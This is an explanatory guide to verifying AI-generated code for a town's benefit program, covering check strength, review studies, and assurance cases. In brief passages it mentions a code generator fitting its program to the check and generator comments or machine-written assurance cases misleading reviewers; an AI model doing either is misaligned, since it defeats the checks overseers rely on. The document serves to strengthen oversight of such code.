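| Main evidence | The result itself | Comparison on every case, or a proof | Long fuzzing runs, a proof of memory safety |
| Protection if a flaw remains | A copy of the data, no network access | Caseworkers confirm refusals | Few permissions, quick updates |

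For a script that merges two address lists, the official can check the merged list and ignore most of the code. If a colleague later wants to run the script every week, the stakes are different and the script needs proper tests.

For the benefit rule, the town can demand much stronger evidence: a comparison with an independently written version on all 30,006 cases, or a proof if there are too many cases to run. The code that fetches incomes needs its own tests either way.

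Testing a parser on random samples of ordinary files shows little about its safety against attack, because an attacker who finds one harmful file can send it repeatedly. The town should choose a language that prevents most memory errors, fuzz the parser for days and have a security specialist read its code. A proof that the parser never accesses memory incorrectly is worth having if the town has the computing resources. The parser should also run without access to the household records, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little.

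### What a pass is worth

Suppose 30% of programs like the town's have a serious flaw, and a check catches 80% of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. Of 1,000 programs, 300 are flawed, and 60 of those pass along with the 700 sound ones. A program that passes therefore has a 60/760 chance of being flawed, or about 8%. The effect of a second check depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first:

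| Checks passed | Flawed programs left | Sound programs | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One | 60 | 700 | 7.9% |
| Two, independent and equally strong | 12 | 700 | 1.7% |
| Two, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 30 | 700 | 4.1% |

In general, let p be the chance of a flaw before the check, m the share of flawed programs that pass and a the share of sound programs that pass. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is

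pm / (pm + (1 − p)a)

These inputs are illustrative, and a real decision needs an estimate of each. To estimate p, the town can count how many of the generator's earlier programs for similar tasks were later found to have a serious flaw. This estimate will probably be too low, because some flaws are never found. The tester can estimate m by running the check on programs with known flaws, and a by running it on programs known to be sound. The known flaws should preferably be real, since planted ones may be easier to find.

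The overlap between two checks is harder to measure. The tester has to run the second check on flawed programs that the first one accepted, and if the first catches 80% of 200 flawed programs, only 40 remain. If the second check catches 20 of those 40, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 35% to 65%, and the chance that a program that passes both checks is flawed is between about 3% and 5%. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) describes a study of this kind, which compares the programs and types of flaw that different verification methods flag. Without such data, the town should assume that the checks overlap, because separately made checks tend to miss the same difficult cases. None of these estimates holds if the generator can fit its program to the check.

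The result also helps decide whether to pay for another check. After the first pass, the overlapping second check has about a 4% chance of finding a serious flaw. If such a flaw would cost the town 100,000 to fix, the check is worth up to about 4,000, but for a script whose failure would cost 100, it is worth only about 4.

### Review by people

Human review has a catch rate too, but programmers are poor judges of whether code is secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students, and gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The assisted group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed. On a database task, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on average they rated their answers as more secure than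 the others did. The groups were small, Codex is long out of date, and after adjustment for experience, the difference across all tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without. Copilot raised the share who got the harder task working from 45% to 91%. None of the solutions checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew that security would count. Only four developers recognised that their solution wasn't fully secure on the first task, and seven on the second. Copilot had no significant effect on these self-assessments, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may be a general problem in security work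 rather than a result of AI assistance.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers who used AI assistants, found that the engineers had shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it during review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated changes received no review.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient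 in general. However, the study had no measure of code quality, so approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved, which would justify the increase.

One way to measure how often reviewers catch flaws is to slip a program with a known flaw into their queue from time to time. The calculation requires this catch rate, and the possibility of a planted flaw gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. Someone must make sure that the planted program never goes into use.

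Hiding who wrote the code from reviewers also helps. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two repairs for each of four vulnerabilities. AI models had written all the repairs, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human repair, and a few said its origin was the reason.

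Better information might help reviewers more than better habits. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a C program together with assertions about what it does. Automatic tools called model checkers then try to prove each assertion, and the proved ones appear in the program as plain-language comments. In a user study, crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about such programs, some with the comments and some without. At least 20 people answered each version of each question, for a total of 400 completed tasks. Those who saw the comments were more accurate on eight questions and equally accurate on the other two. On one question, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

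However, each question was about something stated in a comment, so readers who had the comments could often look up the answer. The study measured how well people understood the programs, not how well they found mistakes. The proofs cover only a version of each program in which every loop runs at most five times, so a comment may be false for the original program.

A true comment can mislead as well. The *Viverra* paper warns that partial specifications may make users think the whole program is correct. For example, "no household above the limit qualifies" is true even of the program that uses "less than". Such comments help the reviewer understand the code, but the reviewer still has to compare them with the requirement and notice what is missing.

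### Review by another AI model

AI reviewers have become good at finding faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Results were much worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Because every change contained a bug, the test doesn't measure how often the reviewers would object to correct code.

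The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. If a person has already approved a program, the second figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer will add.

An AI reviewer's approval is weak grounds for accepting a change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at high effort, costing about 12 cents a review, but it still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

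The value of these verdicts depends on how many changes are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues report that 16.7% of Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. At that rate, about two thirds of the reviewer's rejections would be right, but a pass would only lower the chance that a change is wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. If 30% of changes were wrong, a pass would lower the chance to about 17%. Asking the reviewer again helps little, since it gave the same verdict in all 20 repeated reviews.

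For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may check behaviour that the original request doesn't require, so some of the reviewer's mistaken approvals may have been reasonable. But Shen's organisation makes a tool that relies on AI review, so it had no obvious reason to want such a poor result.

When reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual defect, which a tester can confirm by running the program. A pass gives the tester nothing similar to confirm. Before sending code to an AI reviewer, the tester should remove the generator's comments and description, because Yang and colleagues found that these sometimes misled reviewers. Human reviewers should finish their own reading before they see the AI review. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of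 serious ones.

### Writing down the argument

By now the town has test results, a proof, review notes and a list of open questions. It can combine these into an assurance case, a written argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Someone who took no part in the work can then follow and challenge the argument.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively looking for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains what to do with each one: refute it, reduce the problem, or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. Here is a short case for the claim that the benefit program is safe to use for new applications:

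| Claim | Evidence | Why it might fail | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the rule | It agrees with a caseworker's answers in 18 boundary cases | The caseworker misread the rule | A second caseworker answers separately |
| The calculation meets the specification | A Lean proof that two kernels accept | Both kernels have an unknown bug | Compare all 30,006 cases with a second version, and accept the remaining doubt |
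| The calculation receives the right incomes | Tests with a simulated tax office server, including failures | The tax office changes its data format | The program stops and alerts staff if the format is unfamiliar |
| The town corrects wrong refusals | Each letter states the income and limit, and families can appeal | Some families never appeal | A caseworker rechecks 50 random refusals a month |

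Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. A hollow diamond in this notation marks a claim that still needs support (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025).

An assurance case can look complete and still be weak. The 2011 edition of the ISO/IEC standard for assurance cases specifies what a case must contain but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. Language models can also write convincing assurance cases. If the generator helped write the case, the reader should rerun the tests and proofs behind it.

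The case also helps the town decide what to recheck after a change. A repair to Lean's kernel affects only the second claim. If the tax office updates its server, the tests for the third claim need repeating. Raising the basic limit affects the first two claims, and the caseworkers need new boundary cases. The town should also store a cryptographic hash of the accepted program, so it can confirm that it is running the program it checked.

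A program can need new checks even if nobody edits it. Canada's rules require departments to update their assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Suppose a neighbouring town that records incomes to the penny adopts the benefit program. The Lean theorem and the comparison of 30,006 cases cover only whole-number incomes, so they don't show what the program will do for a family of three with an income of 2,000.50.
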